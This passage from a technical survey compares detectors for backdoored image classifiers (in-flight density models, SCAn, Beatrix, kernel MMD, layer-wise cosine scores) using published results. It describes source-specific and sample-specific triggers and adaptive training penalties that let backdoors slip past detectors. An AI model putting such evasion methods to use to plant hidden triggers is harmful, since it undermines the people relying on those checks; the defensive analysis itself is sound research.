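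Domain shift, a difference between the validation images and the images the network receives in use, threatens both checks in the same way. Fu and colleagues warned in 2024 that novelty detection and retraining can fail when the clean data are "not representative of the input data distribution". Photographs from a new camera, or taken in fog, have unfamiliar features and may also confuse the new classifier. A defender can't simply accept such shifts as harmless, because the image filter used as a trigger also looks like a change of camera settings.

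One remedy is to learn from the inputs that arrive. In the 2020 experiments, a human expert relabelled the inputs flagged during the first fifth of the test data, and Fu and colleagues retrained the classifier on them. On the sunglasses backdoor, with noise added to the validation images, clean accuracy rose from 84.3% to 88.7%. On ImageNet, retraining cut the attack success rate left by the defence from 12% to 0.14%. In *A Feature-Based On-Line Detector to Remove Adversarial-Backdoors by Iterative Demarcation*, Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2022) replaced the expert with an anomaly detector that removes likely false alarms from the flagged inputs. They then trained a support vector machine, a simple two-class classifier, to separate the remaining flagged inputs from the clean validation data, and updated it as more inputs arrived. The scheme can learn only if the first two checks catch at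 least some trojaned inputs.

*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that uses no features, only the labels that the network returns and at most about 30 clean images. It pastes the central part of an incoming image into each clean image and counts how often the label changes to that of the incoming image. A pasted trigger changes the label of nearly every clean image in this way, whereas a piece of an ordinary sign usually does not. If the trigger is in a corner, the reverse test can find it. The detector pastes the centres of clean images into the incoming image, and a label that stays the same indicates a trigger.

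### Comparing an input with an estimate of the trojaned ones

Every check so far compares an input only with clean data. A defender who also had examples of trojaned activations could check whether the input more closely resembles the clean examples or the trojaned ones. Li, Xiang and colleagues built a detector on this idea in *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They call it "in-flight" because it works while the model is in use.

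The detector needs the target class $t$ and an estimate of the trigger, both from an earlier inspection of the model. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Add the estimated trigger to clean images of every class except $t$, and leave the clean images of class $t$ as they are.
2. Run all of them through the network, record the activations of the last hidden layer, and rescale these to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
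3. Fit a separate density model to each class, using a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of a few bell-shaped distributions.
4. When the network assigns a new input to class $t$, compute its density under every model. If the model for class $t$ gives the highest value, accept the label. Otherwise flag the input and name the class with the highest density as its true class.

The estimated trigger may look quite different from the real one. Li and colleagues still expect both to activate the same neurons near the output, because the network learned to use those neurons for the backdoor. They therefore compare activations instead of searching the image for the estimated pattern.

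They tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, and gave the defender 100 clean images per class. The attacker poisoned 1,000 images of one class or 100 images from each of nine classes. They compared the detector with a check from *Neural Cleanse* that flags an input if the neurons most relevant to the estimated trigger are too active. They also compared it with STRIP, which blends the input with clean images and flags it if the predictions hardly vary.

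| Trigger | Source classes | In-flight true positive rate | True class named correctly | Neural Cleanse true positive rate | STRIP true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard | 1 | 99.2% | 83.9% | 98.6% | 8.2% |
| Faint chessboard | 9 | 99.97% | 69.5% | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| Single pixel | 1 | 98.1% | 77.3% | 80.9% | 13.3% |
| Single pixel | 9 | 94.5% | 63.2% | 90.4% | 15.6% |
| White square | 1 | 98.5% | 86.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
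| White square | 9 | 99.9% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 0.1% |

The in-flight detector needs no threshold and raised no false alarms in any row, while the other two flagged about 5% to 6% of clean images. But the test set contained only 900 clean images of the target class, so a detector with an actual false positive rate of 0.1% would have about a 41% chance of flagging none of them. Even a 0.1% rate would be far too high where trojaned inputs are rare.

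On PubFig the detector caught 98.6% of faces with a coloured square and 100% of those with a watermark. Jin and colleagues had reported an AUC of only 0.7085 for kernel density on the watermark trigger, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ. The false positive rate was 14.28% for both triggers, which is two in fourteen. Each celebrity had 20 test images and the defender used five, so the rate probably reflects just two clean photographs that were wrongly flagged. The true rate could be from about 2% to 43%. Five images per class are also very few for fitting a density to thousands of neurons, and comparing densities may have amounted to little more than measuring distances to class averages.

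### When the trigger estimate is wrong

Li and colleagues considered only cases in which the earlier inspection had detected the backdoor and identified the right target class. They also matched the estimation method to the trigger, using one method for the chessboard and another for the pixel and the square, but a real defender doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect.

If the inspection identifies the wrong target class, the detector catches nothing, because it examines only inputs that the network assigns to that class. In the 2020 experiments of Fu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse failed on two of the eleven smaller networks and had to be told the target class on six others, though the networks were chosen to be difficult. In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), the best of three newer methods identified the right class 86.7% of the time and the other two about 80%. *LoRA as Oracle* also reports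 that Neural Cleanse was weak against WaNet, which warps the image instead of adding the fixed patch that Neural Cleanse looks for.

The estimated trigger can also be wrong when the target class is right. Suppose a single neuron's activations have mean 0 on clean images of the target class and mean 3 on trojaned inputs, both with a standard deviation of 1. The defender doesn't know the trojaned mean and has to use the mean that the estimated trigger produces. The detector flags an input if its activation is closer to that mean than to 0.

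| Mean under the estimated trigger | Inputs flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | Above 1.5 | 93% | 7% |
| 6 | Above 3 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | Above 0.5 | 99% | 31% |
| −3 | Below −1.5 | 0% | 7% |

In the last row, the estimate has shifted the neuron in the wrong direction, which makes the detector worse than useless. It would accept an activation of 10, which no clean image comes near, because 10 is farther from −3 than from 0. A plain density score would flag that input. *TED++* (2025) describes a similar weakness in a detector that ranks an input's nearest neighbours by class. An activation can lie far from all clean data and still have the target class as its nearest neighbour. A defender could guard against this by adding a novelty threshold, so that an input must be reasonably close to the clean group as well as closer to it than to the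 other group.

A high success rate doesn't prove that an estimated trigger activates the same neurons as the attacker's trigger, because a universal adversarial perturbation can send many images to one class without using the backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the estimated triggers sent between 93.5% and 100% of images to the target class, about as many as the real ones.

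## Triggers that work on one class or differ for every image

Most of the triggers described so far work on any image, so the network can learn to recognize the trigger independently of the image's content. A source-specific trigger works only on images from certain classes. A sample-specific trigger differs for every image, and one made for one image doesn't work on another. In both cases the network has to combine the trigger with the image's content, so trojaned inputs may produce hidden-layer activations more like those of clean inputs. SCAn was developed to detect source-specific triggers, and Beatrix to detect sample-specific ones.

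### Tying the trigger to the image

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, first measured the effect of an ordinary trigger. They stamped a small box on 200 images of one traffic sign, 0.5% of the GTSRB training set, and labelled them as the target class. The trained network assigned 54.6% of stamped images from all classes to the target, although the training images had the box on only one kind of sign. When they stamped the box on random pictures with no traffic sign, the share rose to 98.7%, so the box alone was nearly always enough and the presence of a real sign weakened its effect.

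To make the trigger source-specific, they added cover images, which carry the box but come from other classes and keep their correct labels. To fit these images, the network has to learn to respond to the box only when it appears with features of the source class. With 2% poisoned samples and 1% cover images in the training set, the box sent 98.0% of images from the source class to the target, but only 4.7% of images from other classes. Even 0.1% cover images reduced the rate for other classes to 12.1%.

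The activation vector of a trojaned input then reflects the original sign as well as the box. When Tang and colleagues plotted the target class along the two directions in which it varies most, clean and trojaned images overlapped.

How much clean and poisoned samples overlap seems to depend on how the defender trains the network. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on the same kind of poison with standard data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. Their plot shows a clear gap between clean and poisoned samples, but they used a different plotting method, t-SNE, which keeps near neighbours together and tends to bring out clusters. The difference between the two results may therefore be smaller than it looks. They also designed other attacks that do suppress the separation.

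Attacks with sample-specific triggers use an extra network to generate a trigger for each image. The input-aware attack trains this network alongside the classifier. Some training images carry a trigger generated for a different image and keep their correct label, so the classifier learns to ignore mismatched triggers. In another attack, ISSBA, the network hides a short text string that stands for the target class in each image as faint noise. The noise varies with the image even though the string stays the same.

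*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022; not the team behind local intrinsic dimensionality) reproduced the input-aware attack on GTSRB. The classifier assigned 99.7% of images with their own trigger to the target class, and correctly classified 96.1% of images with another image's trigger. Because triggers rarely work on other images, the attack defeats detectors that move a suspected trigger from one image to another.

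### SCAn: one group or two

SCAn, short for statistical contamination analyzer, treats each activation vector as a class mean plus a variation:

$$\phi(x) = \mu_t + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the mean of class $t$, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything that differs between images of the class, such as lighting, angle or facial expression. Tang and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution in every class. A smile, for example, should change the activations in much the same way for every person. The defender can then estimate normal variation from all classes together, and an attacker who poisons one class can hardly change that estimate.

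The detector works in four steps.

1. Run a small set of clean images through the network and estimate the covariance $S$ of the variation across all classes.
2. Take the activation vectors of one class in the suspect data and split them into two groups at random. Compute the two group means, move each vector to the group with the nearer mean, and repeat until the groups settle. Distance here means the Mahalanobis distance with covariance $S$.
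3. Measure how much better two groups fit the class than one.
4. Compare the result with those of the other classes.

The measure in the third step is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under each description. For normal distributions with a shared covariance it reduces to a difference of squared distances:

$$J_t = \sum_{x} \left[d^2\big(\phi(x), \mu_t\big) - d^2\big(\phi(x), \mu_{g(x)}\big)\right]$$

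where $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance and $\mu_{g(x)}$ is the mean of the group that contains $x$. If the split matches the division into $n_1$ clean and $n_2$ trojaned samples, Ma and colleagues show that

$$J_t = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}\,\Delta^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the group means. Divided by the number of samples, this is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$, with $\varepsilon$ now the trojaned share. The same quantity decides whether k-means finds the poison in activation clustering. SCAn is therefore close to activation clustering with Mahalanobis distances in place of Euclidean ones. The whitening step in SPECTRE has a similar effect, but it estimates the clean variation from the poisoned class itself.

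Splitting any class in two improves the fit, so $J_t$ is large for clean classes too. For a normally distributed class it comes to at least 2/π, or about 0.64, per sample. A fixed cutoff would have to allow for this, so SCAn uses the other classes as its yardstick. It takes the median of $J$ over all classes and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. A class counts as infected if

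$$J_t^* = \frac{|J_t - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}} > e^2 \approx 7.39$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution.

### From nearly useless to nearly perfect

Tang and colleagues compared SCAn with older detectors on 1,376 source-specific GTSRB backdoors, one for each combination of 43 target classes and 32 triggers. They repeated the comparison with ordinary triggers. The table gives the false positive rate of each detector when it catches 95% of the infected classes or trojaned inputs.

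| Detector | Flags | Ordinary trigger | Source-specific trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Classes | 0% | 77.5% |
| Neural Cleanse | Classes | 9.4% | 95.3% |
| SCAn | Classes | 0% | 0.15% |
| STRIP | Inputs | 1.82% | 75.4% |
| SentiNet | Inputs | 0.08% | 82.6% |
| SCAn | Inputs | 0.20% | 0.32% |

SentiNet cuts out the part of an image that most affects the label and pastes it onto clean images. Like STRIP, it fails because the box has no effect on images from other classes. The older detectors did somewhat better on CIFAR-10, where the false positive rate was 21.1% for activation clustering and 21.6% for STRIP. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so STRIP's random clean images include the source class more often.

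SCAn can work with little clean data because all classes contribute to one covariance estimate. For the results in the table, it used 1,000 clean images, an average of 23 per traffic sign. It still identified the target class when Tang and colleagues cut the clean set to 0.3% of the data.

For each new image, the per-input version of SCAn adds the activation vector to those already stored for the predicted class and splits the class again. It flags the image if the class looks infected and the image falls into the group with fewer clean samples. This has a serious drawback, because a single trojaned input can't make the class look infected. With 100 clean samples, the factor in front of $\Delta^2$ is only 0.99 for one trojaned input, compared with 4.8 for five and 33 for fifty.

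Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn has to process about 50 trojaned images before it reliably detects further ones. Ma and colleagues object that an intruder could have passed an authentication system dozens of times by then. They also measured SCAn's running time on GTSRB at 13.58 seconds per input, because it has to redo the split for every image.

### The case against Gaussian models

SCAn looks for two groups with different means and the same covariance. Ma and colleagues argue that sample-specific triggers leave the means too close together for SCAn to tell the groups apart, and that activations don't follow a normal distribution. When they applied the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard check for normality, to individual features, about 60% failed at the 95% confidence level. Only 5% would fail by chance if the features were normally distributed.

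That is weaker evidence than it seems, because an activation that can't fall below zero, as is common in image classifiers, can't be exactly normal. The test also doesn't measure how much the departure from normality harms a detector. The Mahalanobis distance also summarises a class by its mean and covariance, and it worked well for Kou and colleagues on phone screens.

Their more practical objection is that a defender has too few clean images to estimate a covariance matrix reliably. SCAn avoids this problem by pooling the classes, which requires assuming that they all vary in the same way.

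### What a Gram matrix adds

Beatrix (short for "backdoor detection via Gram matrix") compares channels with one another. Each channel in a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations showing where in the image its feature appears. For each pair of channels, the Gram matrix contains the inner product of their grids, which is the sum of the products of activations at matching positions.

Suppose a layer has two channels and a grid of two positions. On a clean image of the target class, both channels respond at the left position, so their activations are (2,0) and (2,0). On a trojaned image, they are (2,0) and (0,2).

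| Image | Channel means | Channel norms | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Trojaned | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 0 |

The channels are as active as before, but they no longer respond in the same place. ResNet-18 and many other networks average each channel over its grid to produce the last hidden layer. In the example, $\phi(x)$ would be (1,1) for both images, and no density estimate at that layer could tell them apart. The Gram matrix can, because it is computed from the grids before averaging. Harmless shifts also leave it unchanged. If the sign moves right and both channels become (0,2), the inner product is still 4.

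Products can also expose an unusual combination of ordinary values. If clean images activate either of two channels at strength 3 but never both, the product of the two channels is always 0. An image that activates both at the same position keeps each channel within its normal range, but the product is 9.

Beatrix repeats the calculation with higher powers of the activations. If $v_{ik}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $k$, the Gram matrix of order $p$ is

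$$G^{(p)}_{ij} = \Big(\sum_k v_{ik}^p\, v_{jk}^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

A higher power gives more weight to the strongest joint response. The ordinary inner product is 10 whether both channels are (3, 1) or both are (2.24, 2.24). At $p = 4$, the concentrated response gives 9.0 and the even one gives 5.9, so the two can be told apart.

Ma and colleagues first used orders 1 to 9, then found that the false positive rate stopped improving at about four. Using fewer orders also saves time, since the first order alone took 8.9 microseconds per image and all nine took 78.5. These times exclude the network's own computation.

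### Half a million medians from 30 images

For a layer with 512 channels, four Gram matrices have about 525,000 distinct entries per image. For each entry, Beatrix computes the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) over clean images of the predicted class, and it treats any value within 10 MADs of the median as normal. A value $s$ above the upper limit $h$ has a deviation of $(s-h)/h$, and a value below the lower limit is handled in the same way. The image's deviation score is the average over all entries.

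The median and the MAD hardly react to a few odd samples. Take an entry with the values 38, 40, 40, 41 and 90 on five clean images. The median is 40 and the MAD is 1, so the upper limit is 50, and a new image with a value of 75 contributes 0.5. The mean is 49.8 and the standard deviation is 20.1, mostly because of the 90, so a limit of 10 standard deviations above the mean would be 251, which is high enough to make the check almost useless.

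Ma and colleagues confirmed the advantage of medians by replacing them with means and variances, which lowered the per-input F1 score on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 86.0%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the precision, which is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly.

### What the 91.1% measures

The F1 scores below are for the input-aware attack and for ordinary triggers. The defender had 30 clean images per class.

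| Detector | Flags | GTSRB, ordinary | GTSRB, sample-specific | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, sample-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Classes | 92.5% | 11.1% | 79.1% | 42.1% |
| SCAn | Classes | 96.2% | 36.9% | 91.4% | 47.1% |
| Beatrix | Classes | 96.8% | 91.1% | 92.7% | 90.9% |
| STRIP | Inputs | 91.9% | 29.7% | 91.7% | 28.3% |
| SCAn | Inputs | 91.4% | 75.3% | 93.5% | 33.0% |
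| Beatrix | Inputs | 98.1% | 99.8% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

The paper's best-known result, a score of 91.1% compared with 36.9% for the state of the art, SCAn, comes from searching for infected classes on GTSRB. In 43 backdoored networks with one infected class each, Beatrix found 41 of the infected classes and wrongly flagged 6 of the 1,806 clean ones. SCAn found 19 and wrongly flagged 41. MNTD scored highest among the rival methods, at 69.4%, but it only judges whether a whole network has a backdoor, and half the networks in its test set were infected, so its score isn't directly comparable.

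The per-input rows are more relevant to screening inputs, but they overstate the precision a deployed detector would have, because half of the 4,000 test images were trojaned. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix caught 99.0% of the trojaned images with a precision of 95.4%, which implies a false positive rate of about 4.8%. If one input in a thousand were trojaned, the same detector would have a precision of about 2%.

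The comparison also leaves out kernel density, which had done well against the input-aware attack on digits and traffic signs in tests by Jin and colleagues. Their networks and training differed, but a density score can evidently detect trojaned inputs even when the trigger changes with every image. The Gram matrices might help more on faces, where density did worse.

Beatrix also did well on ISSBA, with a per-input F1 score of 98.7% on 200 ImageNet classes, compared with 58.0% for SCAn. On other attacks, at a false positive rate of 5%, it detected 99.99% of traffic signs with a faint reflection as the trigger and 89.9% of CIFAR-10 images warped by WaNet. It detected 75.2% of triggered inputs to a text classifier whose trigger was a generated sentence, and 77.5% of those to a speech recogniser, although that trigger was only an ordinary burst of noise.

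### Comparing two groups with a kernel

To find infected classes, Beatrix uses deviation scores to split the inputs that the network assigned to a class into accepted and flagged groups. The flagged inputs should resemble the accepted ones if the class is clean, since they are then false alarms, but should have a different distribution if it is infected. Beatrix compares the two groups using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which requires no assumptions about the shape of either distribution.

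With a Gaussian kernel, MMD uses the same averages as a kernel density estimate. Let $\hat f_P(u)$ be the density score at $u$ computed from the points of group $P$, and $\hat f_Q(u)$ the same for group $Q$. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \operatorname*{avg}_{x\in P} \hat f_P(x) + \operatorname*{avg}_{y\in Q} \hat f_Q(y) - 2\operatorname*{avg}_{y\in Q} \hat f_P(y)$$

The first two terms measure how densely each group surrounds its own members, and the last measures how densely $P$ surrounds the members of $Q$. A density detector evaluates $\hat f_P$ at one new input, whereas MMD averages $\hat f_P$ over all the members of $Q$ and compares that average with the densities inside the two groups. MMD is 0 when the groups are identical.

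Suppose one neuron has the activations −1 and 1 in group $P$, and −3 and 3 in group $Q$. Both means are 0, so comparing them shows no difference. With $\sigma = 1$, the density of $P$ averages 0.509 at its own points and 0.009 at the points of $Q$, and the density of $Q$ averages 0.500 at its own points. The squared MMD is therefore 0.509 + 0.500 − 2(0.009), or 0.991.

MMD also has the problem of choosing a bandwidth. If $\sigma$ is far too small, each point is close only to itself. The first two terms then become one over the size of their respective groups and the last becomes zero, so the result depends on the group sizes and not on where the points lie.

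Beatrix uses a regularised version of MMD that subtracts a fraction of each of the first two terms. This makes the test more reliable when the groups are small or of unequal size, as they will be if an attacker has sent only a few trojaned inputs. When Ma and colleagues replaced MMD with a Mahalanobis distance, the F1 score for infected classes fell from 91.1% to 75.0% on GTSRB and from 90.9% to 15.4% on CIFAR-10, though the CIFAR-10 result comes from only ten networks.

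Beatrix makes its final decision as SCAn does: it takes the difference between each class's statistic and the median over all classes, divides it by the MAD and applies the same threshold of 7.39. Ma and colleagues state that this gives a confidence of at least $1 - 10^{-9}$, which would be true if the statistics of clean classes followed a normal distribution. But in their own results, 6 of 1,806 clean classes were false alarms, or about one in 300, which is far more than that confidence allows.

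### When every class is infected

Comparing classes works only if most of them are clean. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the network assign images of each class to the next class, so every class is infected and none stands out. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the scaled index fails here, but they point out that most of the unscaled statistics were still much larger than those of the clean classes in a single-target network. A defender could use this difference only after learning from another network what values are typical of clean classes.

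SCAn has the same weakness. With 1% of the training set as clean data, it began to miss infected classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target. More clean data helped as long as fewer than half of the classes were targets.

Such attacks are harder to hide, though. When Tang and colleagues infected more than half of the classes of an ImageNet network, its clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%.

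### Trojaned samples in the reference set

A defender can't always be sure that the reference samples are all clean, especially when the triggers are invisible. In a large layer, where the nearest point dominates the kernel density estimate, a single trojaned reference sample can make later trojaned inputs look more normal than clean ones. Suppose a reference set has 29 clean samples and one trojaned sample. A new trojaned input at a distance of $\sigma$ from the trojaned sample scores at least 0.37/30, or about 0.012, while a clean input at a distance of $3\sigma$ from all 29 clean samples scores about 0.0001.

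Both newer detectors tolerate more contamination of the clean set. SCAn still identified the target class when 17% of the supposedly clean images carried the trigger. Those images inflate its estimate of normal variation, which shrinks the measured gap between clean and trojaned images, but the gap was still wide enough to detect.

Beatrix still identified the infected class when 5 of the 30 reference samples were trojaned. It held up much better than an older Gram-matrix method for detecting inputs unlike the training data. With clean references, it needed only 8 images.

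These results are for finding infected classes, and screening single inputs is probably more fragile. Beatrix scores held-out reference images and sets its threshold from those scores, for example at the 95th percentile. If 5 of 30 reference images are trojaned and score highest, the 95th percentile falls among their scores. A defender who sets a separate threshold for each class would then let through most later trojaned inputs of the infected class, even though the medians had barely moved.

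### An attacker who knows about the Gram matrices

Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls training and penalises differences between the Gram matrices of trojaned images and clean target images. Detection rates are at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Weight of the penalty (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Trojaned inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.7% | 98.1% | 87.2% |
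| 0.1 | 91.8% | 96.2% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.8% | 94.6% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 69.5% | 85.1% | 14.0% |

They emphasise the last row, where the attack defeats Beatrix but ruins the classifier. The row above is more worrying, because the attacker gets nearly half of the trojaned inputs past the detector and clean accuracy is about four points below the 93.9% that the same attack reaches without the penalty. A buyer with no backdoor-free network to compare against might well accept that loss. On GTSRB, Beatrix caught 93.6% of trojaned inputs at the same penalty weight.

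### Tests by other researchers

Several newer attacks evade Beatrix. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a backdoor that leaves the labels of its poisoned samples correct, and reports index values of 1.30 and 0.53 for the target class, far below the threshold of 7.39. *CatBack* (2025) reports a similar failure on tabular data, and *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports one on networks that label every pixel of an image. Such networks don't assign one class per image, so the testers made an awkward adaptation, grouping images by the class that covered the largest area. All three papers promote attacks, so the researchers had a reason to look for cases where detectors fail.

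Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested SCAn, Beatrix and six other methods on twelve attacks, including the source-specific attack of Tang and colleagues and a version of ISSBA. The task was to clean a training set, with 30 clean images per class for the methods that need them. Their own detector had the highest average true positive rate on all three datasets, at more than 99.5%, with fewer than 2% false positives.

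Their method, also called SCR, replaces SCAn's assumption that all classes vary alike. For each training sample, it finds the weighted average of clean activation vectors from the same class that is closest to the sample's own vector. It then subtracts this average, leaving a residual that the clean vectors can't reproduce. For a close-up photograph, for instance, the average consists mostly of clean close-ups, so the residual should be small. SCR then checks whether many residuals in a class point in the same direction, and flags the samples whose residuals extend far in that direction.

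This is relevant to the claim that sample-specific triggers leave no useful difference in means, because a shared direction in the residuals is a difference in means. SCR caught an average of more than 99.5% of the poisoned samples across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. The miss rates for all twelve therefore add up to less than 6 percentage points, so SCR must have caught more than 94% of the poisoned samples in each attack, including ISSBA. At least in that experiment, the triggers differed from image to image but still pushed the activations in a common direction. Ordinary variation within the class could have hidden that direction from simpler methods.

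## Which layer to read, from image classifiers to language models

Most of the detectors described so far read the last hidden layer or one close to it. A network computes each layer from the one before, so if two inputs have identical activations at one layer, they have identical activations at every later layer. A difference between clean and trojaned inputs can disappear partway through the network, and later layers can't restore it.

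The loss of information is clearest in the step from $\phi(x)$ to the logits, which discards at least 502 of 512 directions in a ten-class network. Suppose a smaller network has two neurons in the last hidden layer and the target-class logit is their sum. A clean image of the target class has activations (3,1) and a trojaned image has (0,4), so both logits are 4. A kernel density estimate on the logit gives the trojaned image the highest possible score. In the hidden layer the two vectors are 4.2 apart, and with a bandwidth of 1 the clean image adds only $e^{-18}$, about $10^{-8}$, to the trojaned image's score.

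The last hidden layer can lose information in the same way. Suppose one neuron in a middle layer responds to the shape of the target sign and another to the trigger. A clean target image gives (1,0) and a stop sign with the trigger gives (0,1). If the next layer adds the two values, both images give 1. Training favours combining them this way because both images have the same label. Averaging each channel over its grid also loses information, which is why Beatrix computes its Gram matrices before that step.

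The earliest layers are usually a poor place to look, even though they have lost the least information. A 4×4-pixel white square covers 1.6% of a GTSRB image, and its effect on the first layers is small compared with ordinary differences in lighting and angle. A distance or density score needs a difference that is large relative to the variation among clean images, and the network may take several layers to amplify the trigger that much. The best layer to read should lie after this amplification and before the merger.

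### Finding the layer from clean images alone

In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) looked for this layer in ResNet-18 and the compact network MobileNetV2, on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They backdoored each combination of network and dataset with six attacks. At every layer, they averaged the activation vectors of clean target-class images into a centroid, then measured the cosine similarity between the centroid and other images' activation vectors, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

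In the second half of the network, the activations of clean images turned towards the centroid some layers before those of trojaned images, which turned only once the trigger had taken effect. The two groups were furthest apart after the first turn and before the second, at what Jebreel and colleagues call the critical layer.

A defender without trojaned images can't measure that gap, but can see where the clean images turn. The method relies on this.

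1. For each class, compute the centroid of the clean activation vectors at every layer in the second half of the network, and the average cosine similarity of the clean images to it.
2. Find the layer $m$ at which this average rises most over the layer before.
3. Add up each clean image's similarities at layers $m-2$, $m-1$ and $m$, and record the mean and standard deviation of the sums.
4. When the network assigns a new input to the class, compute the same sum,

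$$s(x) = \sum_{l=m-2}^{m} \cos\big(\phi_l(x), \mu_l\big)$$

where $\phi_l(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $l$ and $\mu_l$ is the centroid of the predicted class. Flag the input if the sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mean.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Layer | Clean images | Trojaned images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
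| 7 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The clean average rises most at layer 8, so the detector uses layers 6 to 8. At layer 10, clean and trojaned images are hard to tell apart. Clean images have an average sum of 1.60, and trojaned images have an average sum of 1.02. If the clean sums have a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold is 1.35, and a typical trojaned image falls well below it.

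### How much the choice of layer matters

Jebreel and colleagues compared their detector with activation clustering and SCAn, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and MobileNetV2 on GTSRB. The defender had 10% of the clean test images, about 100 per class on CIFAR-10 and 29 per class on GTSRB. The table gives true positive rates, with average false positive rates in the last row.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, clustering | CIFAR-10, SCAn | CIFAR-10, layer-wise | GTSRB, clustering | GTSRB, SCAn | GTSRB, layer-wise |
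|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5% | 96.6% | 99.4% | 0.3% | 46.1% | 99.99% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 46.0% | 100% |
| Correct labels | 100% | 0.02% | 100% | 4.8% | 30.5% | 100% |
| WaNet | 99.2% | 98.6% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 54.1% | 100% |
| ISSBA | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Input-aware | 83.0% | 84.2% | 99.1% | 43.9% | 0.1% | 100% |
| False positives | 31.8% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 12.3% | 6.6% | 5.9% |

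These detectors differ in more than the layer they read. A more informative experiment used the BadNets attack on GTSRB and changed only the input to each detector.

| Detector | True positives, last hidden layer | True positives, selected layers | False positives, last hidden layer | False positives, selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.3% | 96.3% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| SCAn | 46.1% | 86.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
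| Layer-wise cosine score | 1.3% | 99.99% | 4.9% | 6.2% |

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)*, a 2024 version of the study, again reports that clean and trojaned images separate poorly just before the fully connected layers of this traffic-sign network.

Yet Jin and colleagues found an AUC of 0.9925 for kernel density in the last hidden layer of a GTSRB network with a white-square trigger. They used a different network and a square four pixels wide instead of two. The scores also differ in that cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. In their network, a few neurons responded to the square at about seven times their clean level, so kernel density might have caught some of the trojaned images that the cosine score missed in the last hidden layer of MobileNetV2. Still, three quite different detectors improved greatly with the earlier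 layers, and following labels through several layers caught a face watermark that kernel density largely missed.

Jebreel and colleagues also ran their detector on single layers of ResNet-18. By their way of counting, layer 9 appears to be the last hidden layer and layer 10 the logits. The true positive rates were:

| Attack | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Three selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
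| WaNet | 68.8% | 98.1% | 59.8% | 0% | 91.0% |
| Input-aware | 88.8% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 2.4% | 99.1% |

If that reading of layer 10 is right, the logits were useless for detecting either attack, while the last hidden layer was excellent for one and mediocre for the other. Summing over neighbouring layers guards against picking the wrong one, but layer 8 alone would have caught seven percentage points more of the WaNet images than the sum did.

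Direction was more useful than distance on the input-aware attack. The cosine score caught 99.8% of trojaned images at a false positive rate of 3.9%, whereas Euclidean distance caught 70.8% at 4.7%. The threshold was 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, which would flag only 0.6% of clean images if their sums followed a normal distribution, but it flagged 5.9% on GTSRB. One likely reason is that the method computes the centroid and the normal range from the same roughly 29 images, which lie closer to their own average than new images do.

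An attacker who controls training can add a penalty that pulls trojaned activations towards the clean centroids at every layer. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, at a penalty weight of 0.9, the layer-wise detector had a true positive rate of 94.2%, while SCAn detected no trojaned inputs. At 0.91, the layer-wise detector's rate fell to 24.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 80.0%. The weight changed so little that these drops look more like a training run going wrong than a firm limit on what an attacker can achieve.

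### Where a trigger travels in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each one by a vector, called a token. Its layers, called blocks, move information between tokens and update each one. Many models add an extra class token, which collects information from the others. The class token's final vector goes to the linear layer, so it serves as $\phi(x)$. A trigger may be obvious in the token for one patch long before it affects the class token.

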